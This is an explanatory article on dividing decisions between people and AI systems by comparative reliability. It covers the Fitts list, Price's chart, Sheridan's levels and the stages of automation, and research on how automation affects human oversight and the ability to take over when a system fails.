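# Dividing decisions between people and AI by comparative reliability

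## What it means to divide decisions between people and AI

Function allocation means deciding which tasks or decisions in a system go to a person and which go to a machine. Engineers have studied it since at least 1951, the year of a much-quoted list of what people and machines each do better. Offices, hospitals and laboratories now face this choice too, because language models (the systems behind AI chatbots) can make many judgments that until recently only people could make. One common approach is to compare the person and the machine on the same cases and give the work to whichever makes fewer or less serious mistakes.

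Suppose a publisher of reference books has to decide whether the sentence "The Danube flows through ten countries" is correct. An editor could look it up, or a language model could give a verdict faster and more cheaply. Checking the sentence is a *function*, meaning work that the publisher needs done, whoever does it. To choose between the editor and the model, the publisher would want to know their *comparative reliability*, which is how often and how badly a person errs on this kind of case compared with an AI system on the same cases.

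The obvious test is to give both of them the same few hundred sentences and score their answers against the *ground truth*, the answers the scorer treats as correct. Deciding what counts as correct takes some care, even for the sentence about the Danube. Moldova has less than a kilometre of the river's bank, and an editor who counts only countries with the river on both sides would mark the sentence false. Both scores therefore depend partly on which convention the scorer uses.

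The publisher might not want to give all the sentences to one party. With *deferral*, the model attaches a confidence to each verdict, and the editor gets any sentence whose verdict falls below a set threshold, say 90 per cent. This depends on the model's *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence. If a model reports 95 per cent confidence in its mistakes, those mistakes never reach the editor. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, cites 2024 research in which models reported confidence between 80 and 100 per cent whatever their accuracy. Those models are old, but the finding is a reason to test calibration before relying on a threshold.

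The editor and the model can also work on the same sentence. In an invented example, out of 100 sentences the editor alone gets 90 right, the model alone gets 94, and the editor gets 92 when shown the model's verdict. This is *augmentation*, because the person does better with the AI than without it, but not *synergy*, which requires the pair to beat the AI alone as well. The model was wrong on six sentences, and the editor caught two of these but accepted the other four, which is *over-reliance*. The editor also overruled the model on four sentences where it was right, which is *under-reliance*. Augmentation without synergy is common. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments and found that on average people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments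 used simple classifiers that predate current language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Who decides, who takes the case, who checks

To decide whether AI should do its fact-checking, a publisher has to settle several things. The first is who handles each class of sentences. For instance, it could give all claims about geography to the model and all claims about living people to the editors. The second is who handles a particular sentence, which can be decided by deferral. The third is who checks the verdicts and what that person can do about a bad one.

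Each of these requires different evidence. Average error rates help with assigning a class of cases, although the party that is weaker on average may be better on some group within it. Routing a single sentence requires some sign, before anyone knows the answer, that the model will get it wrong. Checking is a separate skill, and an editor who is good at establishing a fact from scratch may be poor at spotting the one false verdict among fifty plausible ones. A publisher therefore learns little about the second ability by testing the first.

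Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, draw a related distinction for research teams between an activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn its result into a decision. A "critic" agent in a team of AI agents may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it, and a person can be in the same position. They consider human approval substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Without those powers, the approver may be blamed for an outcome they could not control.

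The AI company OpenAI described an arrangement of this kind in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI said its agents now carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. "AI does the research" and "people are in charge of the research" are therefore both fair descriptions of the laboratory, but neither is much use unless we know which decisions it refers to.

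### What models could and could not do in late 2026

The question is pressing because the range of tasks that models can do at a professional level has grown very quickly. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, tracks this growth with the 50 per cent time horizon, a measure introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a set of mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

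AI has improved similarly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. A client who gave every such project to the best of these systems would still get work below the professional standard on more than half of them.

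Other results from the same month are much weaker. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports equally wide variation at OpenAI, where the company's agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model.

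Researchers call this kind of profile *jagged*, meaning that a model can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another that looks no harder. The word comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarise. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it finished 12.2 per cent more work and worked 25.1 per cent faster. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

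Part of the explanation is how companies train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct results. This can't be the full explanation, because the score on the Remote Labor Index also rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and its freelance projects have no automatic answer key. Anyone allocating work has to compare people and AI separately on each kind of case, because neither a model's overall performance nor a person's sense of which tasks are difficult is a good guide to which will do better.

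### The simple rule and what it takes for granted

The simplest way to use such comparisons is to give each decision to the more reliable party. Since errors differ in seriousness, a careful version compares expected losses. For a kind of case *k*, multiply the rate of each type of error by its cost and add up the results:

loss(*k*) = Σ (rate of error type × cost of that error)

The model gets cases of kind *k* if its loss is lower than the person's. Otherwise the person keeps them.

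Whoever makes more errors should sometimes still make the decision, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose an editor makes ten errors in 100 sentences and a model makes six. Eight of the editor's errors are true sentences flagged as false, which each lead to one wasted lookup, and two are false sentences that go into print. The model wrongly flags one true sentence and lets five false ones through. If a falsehood in print is as bad as ten wasted lookups, the editor's loss is 8 + 20 = 28 and the model's is 1 + 50 = 51, so the editor should keep the job. The model does better only if a printed falsehood is less harmful than about 2.3 wasted lookups.

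The rule is attractive because it replaces habit and professional pride with a test that could favor either people or AI, and because it gives a clear reason to change the division when the results change. But it assumes that reliability can be measured, stays stable, and does not depend on how decisions are divided, and that accuracy is what matters. Each of these assumptions fails in some ordinary situations.

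Published scores can make comparisons between people and AI look more precise than they are. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, have errors in their reference answers, so a gap of two or three points between a person and a model on that test means little. Human scores also depend on how mistakes are counted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts identified. A model that scored 70 per cent would be ahead of the experts on the first figure and behind them on the second.

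Time horizons have the same weakness. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions about how long people take hardly change the rate of growth, but that a systematic error in those human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tests may also overstate the length of task that AI can handle at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from a general capability index, and critics questioned the choice of index, but a gap a tenth as large would still be enough to assign work to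 the wrong party.

Reliability also changes over time. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it more than triples during a six-month trial, while the editor's accuracy probably barely changes. A publisher that tests carefully before allocating decisions will then be acting on results for a model that its competitors have stopped using.

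Dividing decisions between people and AI can change how reliable the people are. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those who knew theirs was imperfect. A test of the recruiters working alone would not have predicted this. Deferral causes a less obvious version of the problem. The editor who got 90 per cent right was tested on a full mix of sentences, but under deferral sees only those the model was unsure about, which are likely to be the hard ones, so the 90 per cent figure no longer measures the editor's accuracy on the sentences they are given.

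Accuracy may not be what people most want from a decision. The publisher may want a named editor who answers to readers for mistakes, even if the model would make fewer of them. Accuracy also barely applies to some decisions. Margondai and colleagues point out that "judgment" covers both the skill of evaluating work and the choice of goals. A scorer can rank an editor and a model on how well they evaluate work. But when OpenAI's staff decide whether to deploy a system, much of the decision is about which goals to pursue, and there is no ground truth for scoring that choice.

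## Lists of what people and machines do better

The idea of giving each task to whoever does it better is older than the computers most offices use. In 1951 the US National Research Council published an 84-page report on the design of air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. They wanted a general answer to the question of which duties in a future control system should go to people and which to machines. One page of the report sets out eleven abilities, six in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which those machines seemed to surpass people. Engineers call this the *Fitts list*, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In plainer words, it comes to this:

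| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing very faint light or sound | Reacting fast to a control signal, and applying great force smoothly and exactly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Doing the same routine task over and over |
| Improvising, and changing a procedure when it doesn't fit | Holding information briefly and then wiping it completely |
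| Keeping a great deal of information for a long time, and recalling the relevant part when they need it | Reasoning deductively, which includes calculating |
| Reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule | Running many complicated operations at the same time |
| Exercising judgment | |

De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that Fitts and his co-authors hedged these statements. They limited the comparison to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might affect the choice. Many engineers treated the list as a set of rules anyway, and a 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that practitioners still used it, or a variant, more than any other technique for allocating functions.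 Fitts himself had called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

### From the list to an allocation

To use the list, a designer breaks a job into functions, asks which ability each function depends on, and looks up whether people or machines are better at it. In a 1951 control tower, for example, spotting a faint blip on a radar screen depends on noticing weak signals, so it goes to a controller. Tracking each aircraft's height until it lands means holding information briefly and then erasing it, and predicting whether two flight paths will cross is calculation, so machines get both. Deciding what to do when a pilot reports a fire while another aircraft is blocking the runway calls for improvisation and judgment, so the controller handles it.

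Assigning a function is harder when it needs abilities from both columns. To check whether the Danube flows through ten countries, someone has to recall facts, count, and decide whether Moldova's few hundred metres of riverbank are enough. In 1951 the list would have matched the recall and the decision to a person and the counting to a machine. The designer has to split the function further or decide which ability matters most. The list is little help with either, because it shows whether people or machines are better at each ability but not by how much.

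### The list against the models of 2026

A designer who followed the list literally today would assign several kinds of work to the wrong party, including work that depends on long-term memory. A current language model can answer questions on far more subjects than any editor, and with a search tool it can look up much of the rest. The editor still has the advantage on things nobody wrote down, such as why the publisher changed its rule about border rivers after a complaint ten years ago. A model's training normally ends before customers start using it, so it can use information from last month's job only if software has kept a record and supplies it.

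The comparison has reversed for induction too. Fitts and his colleagues reported that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could do it. Language models now get their abilities through induction, by extracting regularities from an enormous number of examples. A machine is now the obvious choice for finding a pattern in a million records, though people can still manage with far fewer examples in some cases. A child, for instance, learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

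Machines are also now better than people at detecting faint signals, more because of better sensors than because of AI. Electronic detectors, for example, can register single photons. Whether machines are better at recognizing patterns depends on the kind of pattern. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited face recognition and lip-reading as tasks at which computers beat people under certain conditions.

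Machines can now improvise, as people can. A machine in 1951 followed the procedure its builders had given it, and a person had to step in if the procedure didn't fit. An AI agent that runs into an error can try another method or write a program it needs. People and machines still differ in how often this works, and even the best agents fall below the professional standard on most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

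Judgment has the strongest claim of any human ability to stay on the list of what people do better, partly because the word is so vague. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which supports the claim. Engineers' common recommendation that people make the decisions also supports it. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers 123 sources from after 1983. Few mention the Fitts list by name, but nearly all those that discuss how to keep people involved make this recommendation. The reviewers attribute this to machines' inability so far to develop judgment and expertise. The review is weak evidence about current models, because the reviewers collected recommendations and did not test any system. They also suggest that the old division may have no role in future allocations,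 since machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human.

The machines' column has held up better, though no single machine is good at everything in it. Industrial controllers still react faster than people and apply force more smoothly. A language model can take seconds or minutes to answer, so it is a poor choice for holding a valve at the right pressure. Machines are still better at routine work, although a language model, unlike an ordinary calculator, may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Machines are stronger than ever at deduction, given language models' recent progress in mathematics, and at doing many things at once, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. Erasing information completely has become more complicated, because although software can clear the text of a conversation instantly, engineers find it difficult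 to remove a fact that a model learned in training and may not remove all of it.

By 2015 many people had noticed some of these changes. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 crowdsourced respondents in 103 countries whether people or machines were better at each of the list's eleven abilities. The respondents considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, the reverse of the 1951 view. De Winter and Hancock do not report a reversal for induction, although machine learning was already well established. The survey measured beliefs rather than performance, so it is mainly a guide to what designers are likely to assume when nobody has run a test.

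### Price's chart

A two-column list leaves out the possibility that people and machines both do a task well, or that neither does. Harold Price, a human factors specialist, dealt with this by rating each separately. Writers usually cite a 1985 article for his approach, but Pulliam, Price and colleagues had already described it for the US nuclear regulator in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (1983).

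They plot each function as a point on a chart, with human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical axis, each running from unsatisfactory to excellent. Each axis has a minimum acceptable level. If only the person or only the machine meets the minimum, that one gets the function by default. If both fall short, the designers should consider changing the function, and should include it only as a last resort. Their example is flying an aircraft in the early days of aviation. If both are acceptable, the function ordinarily goes to whichever is substantially better. Near the diagonal, where the two perform about equally, the designers can choose on other grounds, such as cost or what the workers prefer.

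Suppose the publisher will accept no fewer than 85 correct verdicts in 100. With invented scores, the chart would sort its fact-checking like this:

| Kind of claim | Editor | Model | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 90 | 94 | Either: decide on cost or preference |
| Living people | 93 | 78 | Editor |
| Sums and unit conversions | 80 | 99 | Model |
| Private conversations that nobody recorded | 55 | 60 | Neither |

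For unrecorded conversations, the scores of 60 and 55 are both close to what a coin toss would achieve on an even mix of true and false claims. If all errors are equally bad, then under the simple rule of picking the more reliable party, the model would judge these claims because it scored 60. But the publisher would do better to cut the sentence, or to name the person who reported the conversation and let readers decide.

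Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the axes of their chart. They thought each axis combined too many variables to measure, and they reported that data on how well people perform mental tasks hardly existed, so their method relies heavily on expert judgment. The method also includes questions that designers can't answer from the chart. They ask at the start whether automation or human control is mandatory. Once they have a provisional allocation, they check its cost, whether the operators will have the information they need, and whether the resulting jobs are satisfying.

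### Objections to the comparison

Some critics objected to comparing people with machines at all. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that the two are complementary, not comparable. He accepted the facts in the lists. But to compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, and these tend to be machine terms, such as speed and precision. Engineers can usually build something that beats a person at whatever they can describe in this way. If they keep comparing, Jordan warned, they will end up trying to "design the man out of the system". He preferred to start from the idea that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility, so each can supply what the other lacks.

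*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this complaint to the whole field that Fitts helped found. It argues that, from the beginning, engineers used training, design and automation to make people perform as reliably as the machines they worked with.

Half of Jordan's contrast no longer holds, because machines that learn from examples have some flexibility. They can do things that nobody has managed to describe exactly, such as recognising a face. A designer therefore can't assume that a person will make up for a machine's weaknesses, and now has to find out for each kind of case whether the two make different mistakes.

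Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, dispute a different assumption, that a designer can take one task away from a person without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what leaves out automation's most important effects. They would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

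Pulliam and colleagues had described a good example two decades earlier. In a nuclear plant, an automatic device keeps the coolant in one part of the system at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device makes up the loss from the reserves, and the operators may not realise anything is wrong. By the time an alarm sounds, the reserves are empty, and the operators' first response is to try to draw more coolant from them. Holding a level steady is obviously a job for a machine by the standards of the Fitts list, but operators who did it by hand would have noticed they were adding more and more coolant. Automating the task removed a source of information that nobody had listed as a function.

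The same thing can happen at the publisher. An editor looking up the Danube may notice that the next paragraph gives the wrong length for the Rhine. If the model checks only the sentence it receives, that mistake may go into print.

### The list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou reply that approaches based on complementarity don't tell a designer whether to automate a given function. At the nuclear plant, for example, someone still has to decide whether the device or the operators will control the coolant. They add that these approaches are hard to test because they make few predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

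Their own defence treats the list as a scientific theory, whose purpose is to explain which functions designers have automated and not to instruct them. They then apply six criteria that cognitive scientists use to judge theories:

- *Plausibility*: the list captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines take over the work they do better.
- *Explanatory adequacy*: the statements don't contradict each other, and they rest on what psychologists knew about human limits such as fatigue and short-term memory.
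- *Interpretability*: designers can understand it easily.
- *Simplicity*: it has no equations or interconnected parts.
- *Descriptive adequacy*: it matches real systems in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose problems, plan and decide.
- *Generalisability*: it covers physical and mental work, and its broad pattern had survived sixty years of faster computers, even if some of the eleven statements had not.

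De Winter and Dodou add that critics overlook much of the 1951 report. Its authors warned that pilots who relied on automatic landing could lose the skill of landing by hand, and they urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down.

The defence of the report is more convincing than the defence of the list. If practitioners used the list more than any other technique, some of its match with real systems may only show that designers followed it, and even a perfect match wouldn't show that they were right to. The argument about generalisability is also weaker now. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou could point out that people in highly automated systems still did the pattern recognition, induction and improvisation, but current models do a good deal of all three. The regularity that machines take over the work they do better still holds.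 Without the eleven statements, though, it can't be used to predict anything about a particular function until someone measures how well people and machines each perform it.

### An experiment with a robot arm

Designers of robots that work alongside people have often followed the Fitts list without checking that it applies. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested it on a physical task in *Fitts' List Revisited*. Their 26 participants used a tool on the end of a robot arm to polish away simulated damage on a screen, which required moving the tool to the right place and pressing down. The list implies that the person should position the tool, which takes perception and flexibility, and the robot should supply the steady force.

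Each participant did five trials of each of the four ways of dividing the two parts, and the researchers varied the order. When the robot did both parts, the participant supervised it. The researchers made it stray off the damaged area at fixed points, and the participant had to press a button to stop it.

Participants did less harm to undamaged areas when they followed the list, positioning the tool while the robot pressed, than when they swapped roles with the robot, although the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The two arrangements took about the same time. Participants also found the recommended division less frustrating and less physically demanding, and felt more useful in it. Mol and colleagues conclude that the principle behind the list still holds for this kind of work.

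Other results from the experiment complicate that conclusion. The recommended division was less tiring, but neither way of sharing the task improved speed or accuracy over participants who did everything themselves. Having the robot do both parts was by far the fastest arrangement. This is not surprising, because the researchers had tuned it to work near the limit of what a person could physically achieve, but a manager who cared only about speed would have ignored the list and given the robot the whole task. Participants felt least autonomous, useful and engaged in that arrangement, but they rated it about as acceptable as doing the work by hand. Their view might change after months of supervising, which a short laboratory session can't test.

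The experiment also gives some support to Dekker and Woods. When the robot moved the tool, participants had to adjust their pressing to a path they hadn't chosen, and Mol and colleagues think this mismatch may explain the extra damage and frustration. If so, the problem lay in how the two parts of the task fitted together, and separate tests of people's pressing and robots' steering would not have revealed it.

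### What a list can still do

Models now improve so quickly that a statement about what "present-day machines" can do may be out of date before a designer finishes building a system around it. Statements about people stay accurate for longer. Pulliam and colleagues wrote in 1983 that people are poor monitors, and that they learn more slowly and lose attention when a machine does the work. Fitts and his colleagues had given a similar warning in 1951. A list of human limits like these is still useful to designers.

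For the machine, the publisher could keep a list of dated test results. Each entry would give the kind of claim, the editor's and model's scores, and the model version. The publisher can then use Price's chart to decide what to retest first. A better model moves points up the chart, so the functions most likely to pass from the person to the model are those where the model was just below the minimum or slightly behind the person. In the invented example, the model scored 78 on claims about living people, seven points short of the minimum, so the publisher should retest those claims whenever a new model comes out. Sums and unit conversions need only an occasional check that the new model hasn't become worse.

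The eleven original abilities can also serve as a checklist of what to test. A publisher that looked only at accuracy might never check whether the model can recall last month's corrections, or whether anyone can erase a confidential manuscript from it. "Exercising judgment" is too broad to test, so the publisher would first have to say which judgments it means and what result would persuade it to give those judgments to the model.

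## Levels and stages of automation

Under both the Fitts list and Price's chart, a function goes to either a person or a machine. But many functions are shared, and they can be shared in several ways. If the publisher's model finds a mistake in a sentence about the Danube, it could point it out to the editor, propose a correction, or change the text and tell the editor afterwards. Engineers describe such arrangements by their *level of automation*, a step on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine acting without the person.

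### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on vehicles that people control remotely under water. Robots that could do such work alone did not exist, and breakdowns at sea were very expensive. Sheridan and Verplank therefore favoured adding modest computer help while people kept the higher-level planning and decisions. Their scale covers the steps between manual control and full autonomy. Later writers reworded it, and Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a textbook chapter, give it in roughly this form:

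| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a set time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
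| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, and ignores the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the editor is away. At level 5 the sentence about the Danube stays as it was, while at level 6 the model's version replaces it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person finds out about the machine's work. The scale therefore combines who makes the choice with what the person knows about it, though the two can vary separately.

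### Four stages

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four *stages of automation*: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage has its own level. In a hospital, software could diagnose patients while doctors choose every treatment, or doctors could diagnose while software selects the treatment. Dickerson and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator's staff who reviewed function allocation, give the example of computerised procedures in control rooms, which may collect and evaluate plant data but still need a person to oversee them. A plain choice between person and machine can't describe this arrangement.

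Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to triage vulnerabilities, which means sorting reports of security flaws by how urgently they need fixing. The company could automate each stage a little or a lot:

| Stage | Agent at a low level | Agent at a high level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Lists new reports in order of arrival | Searches public databases and scanner results, merges duplicates and drops reports that look irrelevant |
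| Analysing it | Shows which products contain the faulty code | Works out whether an attacker could reach the code and how much harm could follow |
| Deciding | Sets out the options: patch now, wait for the next release, or do nothing | Picks one |
| Acting | Drafts a patch for an engineer to install | Installs the patch and restarts the servers |

Moving from analysis to decision changes what counts as a mistake. Whether an attacker can reach a piece of code has a right answer. Whether to patch it tonight also depends on how bad an hour without the servers would be compared with a break-in. Hornbæk and colleagues note that a system that decides has to make assumptions about costs and values, openly or not. Analysis can supply the error rates in the earlier loss formula, but not the costs, which somebody has to provide.

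The early stages can contain decisions too. If the agent drops a report as irrelevant, it has in effect decided to do nothing about that flaw, and the engineer who makes the official decisions never sees the report. A company that heavily automates information gathering because it seems harmless should check a sample of the reports the agent dropped.

### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage, then considers whether it would change people's workload, leave them unaware of what the system is doing, encourage them to trust it too much, or let their skills fade. If so, the designer adjusts the level. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors, which may require another adjustment, and repeats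 the process as the system develops.

The simple rule of choosing the more reliable party puts reliability first, but the effects on people can change the answer. In an invented example, the company with the vulnerability agent receives ten reports of serious flaws a week. In an ordinary week, the engineers overlook one serious flaw in 20 and the agent one in 50, so a test would favour the agent. Occasionally, though, the agent rates all ten of a week's flaws as harmless. Engineers who make these decisions every day would still catch eight of them, while engineers who have spent months watching the agent decide would catch three.

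| | Missed in an ordinary week | Missed in a bad week | Total if 1 week in 13 is bad | Total if 1 week in 26 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, engineers watch | 0.2 | 7 | 9.4 | 12 |
| Engineers decide, agent analyses | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 14.5 |

The engineers should keep the decision if bad weeks come more often than about one in 18, such as once a quarter. If they are rarer, such as once every half-year, the agent should have it. To find out which case applies, the company needs to know how many flaws its engineers would catch after months of mostly watching.

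The calculation depends on people being a useful backup. If the company received 5,000 reports a week, no team of engineers could take over from the agent, even if they had kept up their skills, so there would be much less reason to put the effects on people first. The company would need some other protection against a bad week, such as a second checker built differently from the first.

### The evidence up to 2014

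A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to measure how much automation weakens people's ability to take over. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, with a higher level or a later stage counting as more automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 would mean that the result always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

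While the automation worked, performance generally improved as the degree of automation rose (0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (−0.34). Workload tended to fall as automation increased (−0.24), although results varied widely between experiments. *Situation awareness*, people's grasp of what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next, also tended to fall (−0.29). Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

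The losses seemed to grow most when automation went from analysing to deciding. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the score for taking over after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues explained this with a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. Operators who have to choose each action must first work out what is going on. If the machine chooses, they can skip that effort, and then they lack the knowledge when the machine stops.

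That explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured how people performed after a breakdown. The scores also indicate how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far they moved, so a designer can't use them in a calculation like the one above. They still count against the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation, since the meta-analysis found no point up to which automation improved performance without drawbacks.

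The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research on people working with AI, includes a related warning from the engineer Mica Endsley that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to when they have to take over. On this view, the reliability that justifies giving a machine more of the work would also make its rare failures harder to repair.

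### Later tests

The systems in those 18 experiments followed fixed rules. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), pointed out that only four of the experiments included participants who weren't students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. When they looked at those four alone, the pattern largely disappeared.

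*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with varying amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The expected changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear.

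Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, who had all worked on the lumberjack effect, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They noted that the automated procedures never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, so it is not surprising that working software helped crews deal with it. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. Each condition also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real difference, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These objections are strong enough to leave the question open for complex work, as Wickens and colleagues concluded.

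Balfe and colleagues also studied a complex control task in *Impact of Automation* (2015), and they favoured automation. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. They thought a middle level might bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

A recent laboratory study found more support for the lumberjack effect. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students judged whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups. The groups did not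 differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they fixed, but students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix them.

Twelve seconds could matter a great deal in a control tower but would make no difference to a publisher. The lumberjack effect is thus a good reason to test how people take over, especially where they have little time, but not to reject automation without a test.

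It is also uncertain how far this research applies to AI. Macnamara (2026) suggests that people may be more inclined to over-rely on AI than on the rudimentary systems in early studies, because it adapts to new inputs and often imitates expert judgment. Schrills and Franke (2026) argue in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that AI intensifies familiar problems without changing their structure, so the older research still deserves attention. Neither point establishes how large the effects are with current models.

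### Objections to levels

Some critics reject the idea of levels altogether. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticised levels in a report on autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), partly a response to that report, includes among its myths the beliefs that autonomy comes in clearly separated levels and that more autonomous machines simply replace people. According to the National Academies, the critics' main complaints are that levels lack a scientific basis, treat people and machines as interchangeable, and fix the division of work in advance.

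The National Academies side with Endsley and David Kaber, who defend levels, and cite four of their replies to critics. First, levels give a definite meaning to the vague term "semi-autonomous". Second, they let researchers study systematically how automation affects workload, awareness and performance. Third, they need not be fixed, because a system can change level during operation. Fourth, designers have to decide how to share control anyway, so they need some way to describe the choices.

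The third reply answers the complaint about fixed divisions. The complaint about interchangeable parts is fair when a designer only picks a number from the ten-level scale, but it doesn't apply to the 2000 procedure, which begins with the ways automation changes people's work. The scientific basis for levels is harder to defend, because Jamieson and Skraaning and their opponents could not settle whether levels predict how people will perform in real workplaces.

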